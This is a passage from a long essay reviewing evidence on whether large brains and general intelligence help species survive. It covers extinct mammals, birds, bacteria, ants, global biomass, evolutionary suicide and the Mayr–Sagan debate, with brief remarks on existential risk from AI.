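Even that figure may be too high. Dembitzer and colleagues fitted a straight line to brain and body size on logarithmic scales. In PsyPost's *Humans are the exception*, the evolutionary biologist Chris Venditti explains that the true relationship is a curve, so very large animals have smaller brains than a straight line predicts. The largest animals in the sample were extinct species, which weighed up to 11 tonnes, compared with 3.9 tonnes for the largest living species. A straight line would make some of these extinct species look small-brained just because they were big. No one has rerun the comparison with a curve, so the size of the error is unknown.

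Body size mattered more than brain size. A model using only body mass and ancestry explained about 81 per cent of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, that improvement justified the extra complexity. The survivors' brains had not been getting bigger unusually fast as they evolved, so their size probably evolved for other reasons and happened to help. Dembitzer and colleagues give the example of elephants, which survived, and the smaller-brained American mastodon, which didn't. But the 11-tonne animal, which went extinct, was also an elephant, from the large-brained order that includes the living ones.

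Abelson returned to the question using fossils and found the opposite of the 2016 study. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Abelson traced 224 carnivore species from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains were much less likely to die out in any given period. Among weasel-sized species, having a brain twice as large was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, but brain size made little difference for the largest tenth of species. Most of this record predates modern humans, so it is the best evidence that intelligent mammals lasted longer in ordinary times. However, it covers only one order, and carnivores may have more use for quick thinking than leaf-eaters do.

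### Birds in new and changing surroundings

Research on birds supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis more consistently, and some of it measures behaviour directly instead of brains. *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds* (Ducatez, Sol and colleagues, 2020) uses reports of birds feeding in new ways. The dataset covers 8,645 species and draws on 204 ornithology journals from 1960 to 2018. Species with more of these reported innovations were at lower risk of extinction, even after the researchers allowed for body size, breeding speed, diet and habitat. More people watch common birds, so counts of innovations partly reflect how closely a species is watched, and researchers can correct for this only roughly.

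McGill Reporter's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* says that flexible behaviour lowered the risk of extinction only when the threat was a change to habitat. It did not help against overhunting. Sol points out in McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunters. The cockatoo in the earlier example has this problem.

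Animals that people have moved to new places provide another test, because their surroundings are unfamiliar. Larger-brained birds and mammals are more likely to establish themselves after such a move. *Smart Moves* found the same for reptiles and amphibians in six of seven regions of the world. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, and the paper suggests that food there may be too scarce to meet the energy needs of a large brain.

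A large brain also seems to help birds live in places where conditions vary. In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) found that among 126 North American land birds, the populations of larger-brained species varied less from year to year. They also found, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Which came first*, that large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, but that birds that already had them were better at moving into variable habitats. As with the Ice Age mammals, large brains seem to have helped in a way they didn't originally evolve for.

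But the same harsh places also suit birds with very small brains. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, studied 2,062 bird species from around the world. They found more large-brained and more small-brained species than expected by chance, and almost none in between, among birds that stay all year in regions with cold, unpredictable winters. The large-brained birds cope by, for example, storing food or switching between ways of finding it. The small-brained ones, such as grouse, have large bodies that hold heat and guts that can digest twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter. They also produce many young, so their numbers recover after a bad year.

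Having a large brain is a more common strategy than having a large gut, but it has not displaced it. Species seem unable to combine the two, because a large brain and a large gut both use a lot of energy. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions but leave for the winter don't split into large-brained and large-gutted species, which suggests that winter causes the split.

Two studies of individual birds suggest ways a larger brain might prevent deaths. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 birds that people had taken to a taxidermist. Those killed by traffic had relatively smaller brains than those that died of other causes, but not smaller hearts, livers or lungs. Because all the birds in the sample were dead, the study can't show that larger-brained birds lived longer overall. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in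 alternative prey* compared small birds caught by pygmy owls in Finland with birds that escaped. The birds that escaped had larger heads than those caught only when the risk from owls was high, much as larger brains helped female guppies that shared a stream with a predator.

### The end of the Cretaceous

Mass extinctions are a harsher test, because a lineage that does well for 40 million years can still disappear in one catastrophe. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid impact darkened the sky, stopped plant growth and wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. The traits that palaeontologists link to survival have little to do with intelligence. Few land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived. Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky estimated in 1992 that about 90 per cent of freshwater vertebrate species in eastern Montana survived, compared with only 12 per cent of those on land.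 Many freshwater food chains start with dead plant matter, which remained available when living plants failed. Daniel Field and colleagues argued in 2018 that the collapse of forests wiped out tree-dwelling birds, while ground-dwelling birds survived.

Mammals probably survived the end-Cretaceous extinction because they were small, ate many things and could shelter underground. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned fossil skulls for *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022) and found that relative brain size at first fell, because mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains. Brains began to catch up only around 10 million years later. By then mammals had already become the largest animals on land, so they did not take over by outthinking their rivals.

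Birds may be a partial exception. In 2021, Christopher Torres and colleagues described a skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed seabird from before the extinction, whose forebrain was smaller than those of living birds. They suggest that a larger forebrain and sharper senses helped the ancestors of modern birds survive the extinction. Their evidence comes from very few skulls, and the surviving birds also differed in other ways from those that died.

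David Jablonski's work on fossil clams and snails suggests why a long record of success might not protect a lineage in a catastrophe. In ordinary times, lineages lasted longer if they had many species or if their individual species were widespread. Neither trait helped at the end of the Cretaceous, when the only trait Jablonski found to help was a wide geographic range for the lineage as a whole. If a large brain works in the same way, the advantage Abelson's carnivores had would have disappeared in a mass extinction.

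### Possible explanations for the conflict

The kind of threat could account for some of the difference between mammals and birds. González-Suárez and Revilla (2014), in *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process*, found that large, widespread mammals usually face hunting or other exploitation as well as habitat change, while small mammals with narrow ranges face habitat change alone. Of the 273 species in Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' sample with any listed threat, people exploited 228. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' result may therefore mostly reflect hunting, which innovation did not protect birds from either. Only 40 species in their sample faced habitat loss without exploitation, and 11 of those were in the threatened categories, too few to show whether large-brained mammals cope with habitat change as well as innovative birds do.

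Hunting can't be the whole explanation, because people also hunted the Ice Age mammals, and the larger-brained ones survived more often. The findings may differ because studies of living species leave out those that have already died out. Suppose a region starts with 100 small-brained and 100 large-brained species, and an early wave of extinctions removes 50 small-brained and 20 large-brained ones. The small-brained survivors are mostly small, fast-breeding animals, and only 5 of the 50 are now endangered, compared with 20 of the 80 large-brained survivors. A survey of living species would find 10 per cent of the small-brained ones endangered and 25 per cent of the large-brained ones. Over the whole period, though, the small-brained group did worse, with 55 species extinct or endangered compared with 40.

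These numbers are invented, but something like this did happen. In Dembitzer and colleagues' data, the largest living relative of the glyptodonts is a 7-kilogram armadillo, while the largest extinct one weighed about 1.5 tonnes. Abelson proposed a similar filter for body size in North America, where many large species no longer count as endangered because they have already died out or have recovered under protection.

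In both of Abelson's studies, brain size mattered most in small-bodied species, but larger brains were associated with survival in fossil carnivores and with a higher risk of extinction in living mammals. Body size alone therefore does not explain why the findings conflict. Abelson's explanation is that human pressure has become too intense for any behavioural advantage to offset.

The speed of that pressure may matter as much as its strength. Learning helps most when animals survive their first encounters with a threat and meet it again, and slow breeding does the most harm when deaths rise suddenly. Hunters with spears took thousands of years to spread across the world, which may have given some animals time to become wary. People with guns and chainsaws can empty a forest within one ape generation. This difference could explain both the Ice Age and Red List results, but that is a guess,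 because none of these studies compared threats by how fast they arrived.

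## Bacteria, horseshoe crabs and success without high intelligence

Bacteria often survive sudden threats, such as a newly invented drug, because the population adapts even though a single bacterium can learn very little. When guns arrive just as suddenly, a population of apes can disappear before its members learn to fear them.

### How a population adapts without thinking

Suppose a mutation that protects a bacterium from a drug arises by chance once in every billion cell divisions. Ten millilitres of laboratory broth can hold ten billion bacteria, so if they all descend from one cell, the mutation will have arisen about ten times on average. The chance that it never arose is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. When someone adds the drug, almost every cell dies and the descendants of the few mutants take over. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943, using a virus that attacks bacteria,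 that such mutants exist before the threat appears. The number of resistant cells varied widely between identical cultures, as expected if the mutations had arisen by chance, some early and some late, before the virus arrived.

A population can also overcome a harder problem in stages. In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues built a dish more than a metre long and filled it with bands of antibiotic, each about ten times stronger than the one before. The gut bacterium *E. coli* spread until it reached a band it could not enter, and stopped until a mutant appeared that could grow there. In less than two weeks, bacteria were growing in about a thousand times the dose their ancestors could tolerate.

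Fast reproduction makes this possible. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. At that rate, one cell's descendants would weigh nearly 5,000 tonnes after a day if the food didn't run out. A population that has lost nearly all its members can therefore recover within hours.

Bacteria also pass genes to one another, sometimes between species. Japanese researchers found in 1959 that dysentery bacteria could acquire resistance to several drugs at once from other gut bacteria. A cell can therefore receive a defence in one step that took other populations many generations to evolve. Some of these defences are very old. In 2011, researchers reported resistance genes in permafrost that had been frozen for 30,000 years.

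Other bacteria survive by doing almost nothing. Many antibiotics attack processes that only active cells carry out, so a few dormant cells can outlast a treatment that kills all the others. Keeping some cells dormant insures against such threats, just as producing a random mix of wet-year and dry-year specialists insures against changes in the weather. Inactivity also saves energy, which lets bacteria live on too little to support any animal with a large brain. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that about 90 per cent of the world's bacteria by weight live deep underground or below the seabed, where they take between several months and thousands of years to replace their own mass.

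This kind of adaptation has limits that thinking does not. Natural selection can't preserve a mutation just because it will be useful later. If resisting each of two drugs takes a different one-in-a-billion mutation, a population can easily evolve resistance when it meets the drugs one after the other, but it is very unlikely to contain a cell with both mutations when it meets them together. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Gene exchange weakens the tactic, since a cell can acquire both defences together. Adapting this way can also require more deaths than many species could survive. A bacterial population can recover within hours from losing 99.99 per cent of its cells, but an ape population that lost the same share would die out.

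### Ants and coordination without a clever individual

Ants have brains of about a quarter of a million neurons, yet they can coordinate within their lifetimes, without waiting for natural selection. In 1989 Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge to food with one branch twice as long as the other. The ants chose at random at first, leaving a scent trail as they walked. Those that took the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up faster there and drew more ants. The colony usually settled on the shorter route, even though no ant had compared the two.

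But when the researchers added the short branch only after a trail had formed on the long one, the colony usually kept using the long branch. An animal able to compare the two lengths could have switched. Like the digging wasp's routine, the trail rule works well on the problem it evolved to solve and can fail when someone changes the problem.

Ants have done well without high intelligence. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, weighing more than all wild birds and mammals combined. Some ants were farming fungus tens of millions of years before humans began farming.

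### Who weighs the most

Bar-On and colleagues measured success in a way that ignores intelligence, by estimating how much carbon each group of living things contains:

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Crops (included in plants) | 10 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 |
| Termites | 0.05 |
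| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Domestic poultry | 0.005 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

Humans make up about one part in 9,000 of total biomass, and Klotz concludes that by this measure general intelligence is among the least successful strategies in the history of life. The comparison is unfair because it compares one species with whole kingdoms. Land arthropods, mostly insects, contain 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon. Even if all of that belonged to the roughly one million described insect species, the average species would have about 200 tonnes, while humans have 60 million. Humans rank near the top among single species, but krill are close behind, so a species can reach a very large biomass without high intelligence.

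The bacterial figure could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and leaving out the slow-living cells underground reduces it to about 9 billion tonnes. Plants stay far ahead even without their stems and trunks, which make up about 70 per cent of their mass and are mostly inert wood. *The sizes of life* found that living mass is concentrated at two extremes of body size, in microbes and in organisms of around ten tonnes. The ten-tonne organisms are mainly trees, which, like microbes, have no brains.

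Changes over time show human influence better than the totals do. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute of Science estimates that wild mammals weigh 60 million tonnes. Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues calculate that the total mass of mammals has quadrupled since before the Ice Age extinctions, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people have relied on this comparison without accounting for its uncertainty.

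Milo (2025) measured movement instead, which combines how much living things weigh with how far they travel. By this measure, humans move about 40 times as much as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Marine animals moved even more than humans, but industrial fishing and whaling have halved their total since 1850. These figures support a claim about control, which a count of carbon does not measure.

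### Prospering through someone else's intelligence

Livestock outweigh humans, and crops contain five times as much carbon as all animals combined. Neither needed general intelligence to multiply. They had traits that humans wanted, so humans cleared land for them, fed them and killed their competitors.

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, while domestic cattle now number more than a billion. Domestication did not require a larger brain. Domestic pigs, for example, have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same body size.

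If success means leaving many descendants, being useful to humans has worked better than being clever for almost every large mammal. But livestock have multiplied without gaining control over their numbers, and they could lose most of their population for reasons unrelated to how well they cope with their surroundings. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them.

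### When brains shrink

Some lineages that evolved larger brains later evolved smaller ones, which would not happen if greater intelligence were always worth having. *Myotragus*, a small relative of goats, lived on Majorca and Menorca for about five million years with no large predators. In 2004 Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà reported that its brain was about half the size of those of similar-sized living relatives. Its eyes had shrunk too.

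In the earlier example of a plateau, an animal did best with 9 units of intelligence. If living on a safe island halved the benefit of each level of intelligence, the best level would fall to 2.25 units. A modest drop in the usefulness of intelligence can therefore greatly reduce how much of it an animal should evolve.

Parasites can lose even more, because the host finds food and avoids predators for them. *Sacculina*, a relative of barnacles, starts life as a swimming larva with limbs. The adult grows through a crab's body like roots and has no limbs, no gut and very little nervous system.

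Brains may have shrunk even in a toolmaking species. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about a third the size of a modern human's. Some researchers think it descended from the larger-brained *Homo erectus*, which would mean its brain shrank, while others trace it to an ancestor whose brain was already small.

Islands don't always have this effect. In 2018 Ferran Sayol and colleagues found that birds on oceanic islands tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, perhaps because they can't fly away when conditions worsen. *Myotragus* also only partly supports the case for small brains. It lasted far longer than *Homo sapiens* has, but disappeared at around the time humans reached its islands, about 4,500 years ago.

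### Klotz's case against general intelligence

Klotz prefers to measure success by persistence, and *Homo sapiens*, at 300,000 years old, has a very short record. By Klotz's figures, crocodilians go back about 250 million years, sharks more than 400 million, horseshoe crabs more than 450 million and photosynthetic cyanobacteria around three billion. Some fossil sulphur bacteria show almost no visible change over 2.3 billion years. Klotz concludes that a lineage can last a very long time without general intelligence, and that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps survival over such periods.

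Klotz calls the more ambitious part of the argument the existential risk paradox. Humans can now endanger their own species through nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics, ecological collapse and perhaps misaligned AI. Klotz argues that these dangers come from intelligence itself, because an ability to change the world in many ways includes an ability to wreck it. For example, the knowledge that lets people cure diseases could also let them design worse ones. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, so Klotz suspects that any technological species would soon become able to destroy itself. On this view, an artificial general intelligence would create the same danger even if its goals were good.

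### One species against whole lineages

The age comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares a whole group of species, horseshoe crabs, with a single species, *Homo sapiens*. The four living species of horseshoe crab are much younger than the group's oldest fossils. It would be fairer to compare the whole group with vertebrates, which include humans and are more than 500 million years old. Palaeontologists often estimate that mammal species last about a million years on average, so humans are at an early stage, and their short history does not make them an obvious failure.

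A deeper problem with comparing lineage ages is that they partly measure resistance to change. Everything alive today descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, so a human's ancestry is as old as a cyanobacterium's. The horseshoe crab's lineage counts as ancient because its members still look much as they used to, while the human lineage counts as young because it changed. Lineage age therefore leaves out the success of groups that survived by evolving into something else. Even unchanged fossils show only shape, and bacteria can alter their chemistry a great deal without looking different.

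Klotz could reply that the comparison is between strategies, not ancestries. The horseshoe crab's way of life has lasted hundreds of millions of years, while living by general intelligence is recent. This is a good reply, but it compares a single example of general intelligence with the survivors from an enormous number of simpler lineages.

*Evolutionary suicide* (2005) points out that most species that ever lived are extinct. Like horseshoe crabs, trilobites had hard shells, lived on the seabed and lacked anything like general intelligence. They lasted about 270 million years and diversified into thousands of species, but left no descendants. If 1,000 simple lineages each had a 1 per cent chance of lasting 450 million years, about ten would survive, and anyone who looked only at those ten would think simplicity was safe. Klotz accepts that survivorship bias affects the comparison, but answers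 that some simple lineages have lasted and no intelligent one has yet. That is true, but it doesn't show whether intelligence raises or lowers a lineage's odds of survival.

The short human record can't settle that either. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 100,000 each year, humans would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years, so it was probably lower. But nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Even if they had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, humans would have had a 44 per cent chance of still being here.

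### Simple organisms that endanger themselves

One of Klotz's own examples counts against the claim that only general intelligence endangers the organisms that have it. Klotz credits cyanobacteria with producing the oxygen that later life needed, but does not mention that this oxygen may also have cooled the planet. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, describes how oxygen rose from a trace to perhaps 1 per cent of the atmosphere about 2.45 billion years ago and removed methane, a gas that had helped keep the planet warm. In some of the glaciations around that time, ice reached close to the equator. *The paleoproterozoic snowball Earth* (2005) also argues that the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis triggered a climate disaster, though it questions the evidence that this photosynthesis began hundreds of millions of years earlier.

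Oxygen was also poisonous to much of the life that existed then. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* reports that many researchers think it caused large-scale extinctions, although the fossil record of microbes is too poor to count the losses. Some organisms that can't tolerate oxygen survived, and *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut* notes that they are still widespread in places without it, including mammals' guts.

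Cyanobacteria need light, so ice near the equator must have endangered them as well as their neighbours. Klotz could fairly stress that they survived. They also took a very long time to transform the atmosphere, while humans developed several ways to endanger themselves within about a century. Humans seem to differ in how quickly and in how many ways they have endangered themselves, but not in doing so on a planetary scale.

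Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium in a sugary broth. As it fed, it released acids, and within 24 hours the broth was so acidic that the researchers could find no living cells. Adding enough of a chemical that limits acidity saved the population, and so did moderate doses of antibiotic, alcohol or salt, because they slowed the bacteria's growth. Of 21 soil strains that strongly altered the acidity of their surroundings, five wiped themselves out in this way. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that eating sugar quickly benefits each cell even when it kills the population, since a cell that held back would lose food to its neighbours.

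Darwin believed that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, show how it could drive a whole population extinct, a process that biologists call evolutionary suicide. In the simplest version of their model, consumers harvest a resource of density *N* with intensity *s*, turn what they harvest into offspring with efficiency *e*, and die at rate *m*. At equilibrium, births match deaths:

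esN = m, so N = m/(es)

A rare mutant that harvests with intensity *s′* then grows at the rate:

es′N − m = m(s′/s − 1)

This is positive whenever *s′* is greater than *s*, so a greedier mutant always spreads. One that harvests 10 per cent harder takes over and lowers the equilibrium resource by about 9 per cent, and a still greedier mutant can then do the same. The resource in the model can't sustain itself once it becomes too scarce. Eventually the two populations swing up and down, and then both collapse.

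There is less evidence that this happens in nature. López‐Sepulcre and Rankin (2005), in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, could cite only three suggestive studies. Laboratory populations of another soil bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, provide more direct support. When they starve, the cells gather into a structure in which a minority become hardy spores. Some mutants produce few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups, and *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that their spread has sometimes caused populations to crash or die out. David Jablonski's *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists possible milder cases among larger organisms, in which a trait that benefits individuals, such as large bodies in mammals or self-fertilisation in plants, may make the species more likely to go extinct.

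The death of all the bacteria in a flask does not make their species extinct. Klotz could reasonably object that soil bacteria live in countless separate patches, so one patch can poison itself while the rest survive. Dormancy may also protect them. *A Stochastic Adaptive Dynamics Model for Bacterial Populations* (2021) found no evolutionary suicide in simulations of bacteria that could become dormant, and conjectured that dormancy prevents it. Humans have fewer separate patches because everyone shares one atmosphere.

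These cases have unrestrained competition in common, rather than intelligence. Intelligence gives competitors more powerful tools, but each would be worse off for holding back even without it. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) treats human agriculture, cities and warfare as further ways organisms alter their surroundings, possibly to the point of ecological suicide. The role of competition also weakens Klotz's claim about AI, since the danger from well-intentioned AI systems would depend on how they competed and what restrained them, as well as on how intelligent they were.

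Restraint can evolve without intelligence. According to Ratzke and colleagues, some *Burkholderia* bacteria detect how crowded they are and change their metabolism before they poison themselves, while mutants that lack this ability die. But this mechanism could evolve only because many populations had faced the danger before. Humans have to avoid a global nuclear war without having gone through one first, and only foresight can help with that.

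### Asteroids and the end of the Earth

Foresight could also prevent catastrophes that humans did not cause. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection and agrees that no species without intelligence could deliberately stop a mass extinction. But Klotz replies that no species has yet shown it can save itself, and that humans have been creating dangers faster than they learn to control them.

Humans have begun to develop defences against asteroids. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its 12-hour orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was around 10 kilometres wide and probably roughly 240,000 times as massive as Dimorphos, so DART did not show that humans could deflect an object of that size. Detection is further along, and astronomers have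 already found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre.

Whether this makes up for the dangers of intelligence depends on the period. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human causes. Both figures are personal judgements and cover a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. If they are roughly right, intelligence currently creates far more risk than it could remove by deflecting asteroids.

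Over hundreds of millions of years the balance could reverse, but only if humans or their successors first reduced the risks they create to a very low level. Large impacts that are unlikely in any one century become likely over such a period. Watson estimates that Earth can support complex life for 5 or 6 billion years, of which about 4.5 billion have passed. Horseshoe crabs cannot leave Earth before that time runs out. An intelligent species might be able to move itself and other living things elsewhere, though Watson also mentions that bacteria might be able to travel between planets inside rocks.

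## The Mayr–Sagan debate on whether evolution favours high intelligence

If high intelligence were a great advantage everywhere, evolution should have produced it many times, as it has produced eyes and wings. In 1995 the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan disagreed about why only one species has built a civilisation. Their exchange, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, was about whether to search for radio signals from other planets, but much of it concerned how likely evolution is to produce a species that could send them.

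### The exchange

Mayr argued from how rarely high intelligence has evolved. Bacteria and similar cells were the only life on Earth for about two billion years, and none evolved intelligence. Animals later split into 60 to 80 major groups, and only one of these, the chordates, led to high intelligence. Within the chordates, it appeared in only one of about 24 orders of mammals. Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed, and only one founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved independently scores of times.

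Mayr could think of only two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence. One is that natural selection may not favour it, since millions of species get along fine without it. The other is that it may be extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains need so much energy. Mayr also cited a suggestion that human ancestors could evolve large brains only after they left the trees, when mothers had their arms free to carry infants who were helpless while their brains grew.

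In *The Astrobiological Cat*, Slijepcevic credits Mayr with the bolder claim that being stupid is more advantageous than being smart. Mayr did not argue this in the exchange. Even if high intelligence is hard to evolve, it could still be very useful to a species that has it.

Sagan replied that a civilisation need not come from anything like a human. Any creature able to build a radio telescope would count, and many unlikely routes to such a creature could add up to a good chance that one would evolve. Sagan also thought that smart creatures do better than stupid ones, "other things being equal", and that fossils showed a general trend towards intelligence.

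Mayr answered that if being smart were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart. Sagan pointed out that single-celled organisms are our ancestors, so in a sense they did. This is a weak reply, because most of their other descendants stayed simple, which was Mayr's point. But Mayr didn't address Sagan's qualification, "other things being equal". A plant can't move to a better spot, so it would gain little from working out where one is. Other things are rarely equal even in animals; the large-brained guppies, for example, had fewer offspring.

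Sagan's best argument was that Mayr "cannot have it both ways" on extrapolating from Earth. If Earth is a fair sample of planets with life, then a typical one produces a civilisation with billions of years to spare. If it's wrong to extrapolate from one planet, then Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is no evidence about the others.

### Counting species or counting planets

Mayr's count is about the chance that a species founds a civilisation, but the search for signals depends on the chance that a planet produces one. The chance per planet can be high even when the chance per species is tiny. If a planet produced 50 billion species, and each had an independent 1 in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, the planet would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

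Species are also a poor unit to count because they aren't independent trials. A new species of beetle inherits a beetle's brain and has no real chance of founding a civilization. If only 20 lineages ever had large brains and a way to handle objects, humans would be one success in 20.

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has suggested a better comparison, using landmasses that were isolated for tens of millions of years. Animals evolved largely independently in Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand, and none of these places produced a species like humans before humans arrived. This supports Mayr, although high intelligence has fewer chances to evolve on a small landmass than on the whole planet. South America did produce capuchin monkeys, which crack nuts with stones.

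The comparison with eyes is also uneven, because "eyes" covers everything from a snail's to an eagle's, while "high intelligence" means only the most extreme case. It would be fairer to compare eyes with learning and problem-solving, which have evolved to an advanced level more than once.

### Evidence that observers were not bound to see

Earth is also a biased sample. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Either way, every species able to ask which is true will find that evolution produced its own intelligence. Because of this selection effect, the existence of humans may not be evidence of how often intelligence evolves.

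Some philosophers disagree, citing the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Under this assumption, a theory that implies a thousand times as many civilisations as another is a thousand times likelier, other things being equal. This would be strong evidence against intelligence being extremely rare, almost regardless of what biologists found. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) do not use this assumption in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, partly because it would also make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain, regardless of what astronomers observed.

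Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved the abilities needed to become observers, which biases the evidence from the human line. Evidence from other animals, such as crows and octopuses, avoids much of this bias because nothing guarantees that they evolved those abilities too.

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans (years ago) | Example of advanced cognition |
|---|---|---|
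| Chimpanzees and bonobos | About 6 million | Make tools for later use |
| Elephants | About 100 million | Use tools and show some sense of number |
| Dolphins | Nearly 100 million | Some carry sponges to protect their snouts while foraging |
| Crows and parrots | About 300 million | A captive crow bent a wire into a hook to lift out food |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million | Carry coconut shells to use as shelters |

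The ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Birds and mammals have also evolved separately since their last shared ancestor. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that crows and parrots have such densely packed neurons that some of these birds have as many in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains.

Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that intelligence like a crow's or an elephant's evolves outside the observers' own lineage on 1 per cent of planets with observers, or on all of them. Finding it outside the human lineage on Earth would make the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving such a brain from a simple nervous system was probably not extremely hard.

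They caution that all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and possibly other lucky features that nobody has noticed. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies, for example, evolved largely separately but use some of the same inherited genes. A crow's way of thinking could also be a dead end, much as early chess programs beat people at chess but could not be extended to other problems. And none of these animals helps to estimate how hard it was for evolution to get from a crow's or chimpanzee's abilities to a human's.

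Octopuses and dolphins suggest that intelligence alone is not enough. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so each octopus has to learn nearly everything for itself. Dolphins live long lives in groups, but they have no hands and cannot make fire under water.

### Whether cleverness is one thing

In his remark about being smart, Sagan treats intelligence as a single quality that evolution can favour. Human intelligence comes close to this, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared component the general factor, or *g*.

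The evidence for a general factor in other animals is mixed. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their scores. Even if the five tasks were completely unrelated, the largest factor would account for at least 20 per cent. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees in 2010, but William Hopkins and colleagues found one in 99 chimpanzees in 2014. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.19, which means that an animal's score on one task predicts less than 4 per cent of the variation in its score on another. Some of that correlation could come from health or boldness, since a sick or frightened animal is likely to do badly on every task.

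Cognitive abilities seem to be more strongly correlated across species than within them. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species using reports of tool use, new behaviours, learning from others and similar abilities, and found that a single factor explained most of the differences. Some primate lineages therefore seem to have become more intelligent in general. But if abilities are only weakly correlated within most species, selection for one of them, such as remembering where food is buried, may improve the others very little. Evolution could then produce many animals that excel at particular tasks without making any of them more generally intelligent.

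### A trend without a push

The cleverest animals alive today are far cleverer than any that lived 500 million years ago, so Sagan was right that the maximum has risen. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this does not require a push towards complexity or intelligence. Life began close to the simplest form it could take, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Gould compared it to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter, because the wall blocks the other way.

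Random change alone can raise the highest intelligence found among lineages. Suppose 1,000 lineages start with an intelligence of zero, the lowest possible, and at each step each lineage goes up or down by one unit with equal probability, except that none can go below zero. After 100 steps, the middle lineage will be at about 7 units and the highest at about 33. After 400 steps, the middle one will be at about 13 and the highest at about 66. The highest intelligence has doubled although nothing favoured going up, which is called a passive trend.

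In a driven trend, increases are more likely than decreases. If 60 per cent of the steps went up, the average lineage would reach about 80 units after 400 steps, and hardly any would remain near zero. In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea described three ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart in real data:

- The minimum usually rises in a driven trend but stays put in a passive one.
- Among lineages well away from the minimum, descendants exceed their ancestors more often than not if the trend is driven. If it is passive, increases and decreases are about equally common.
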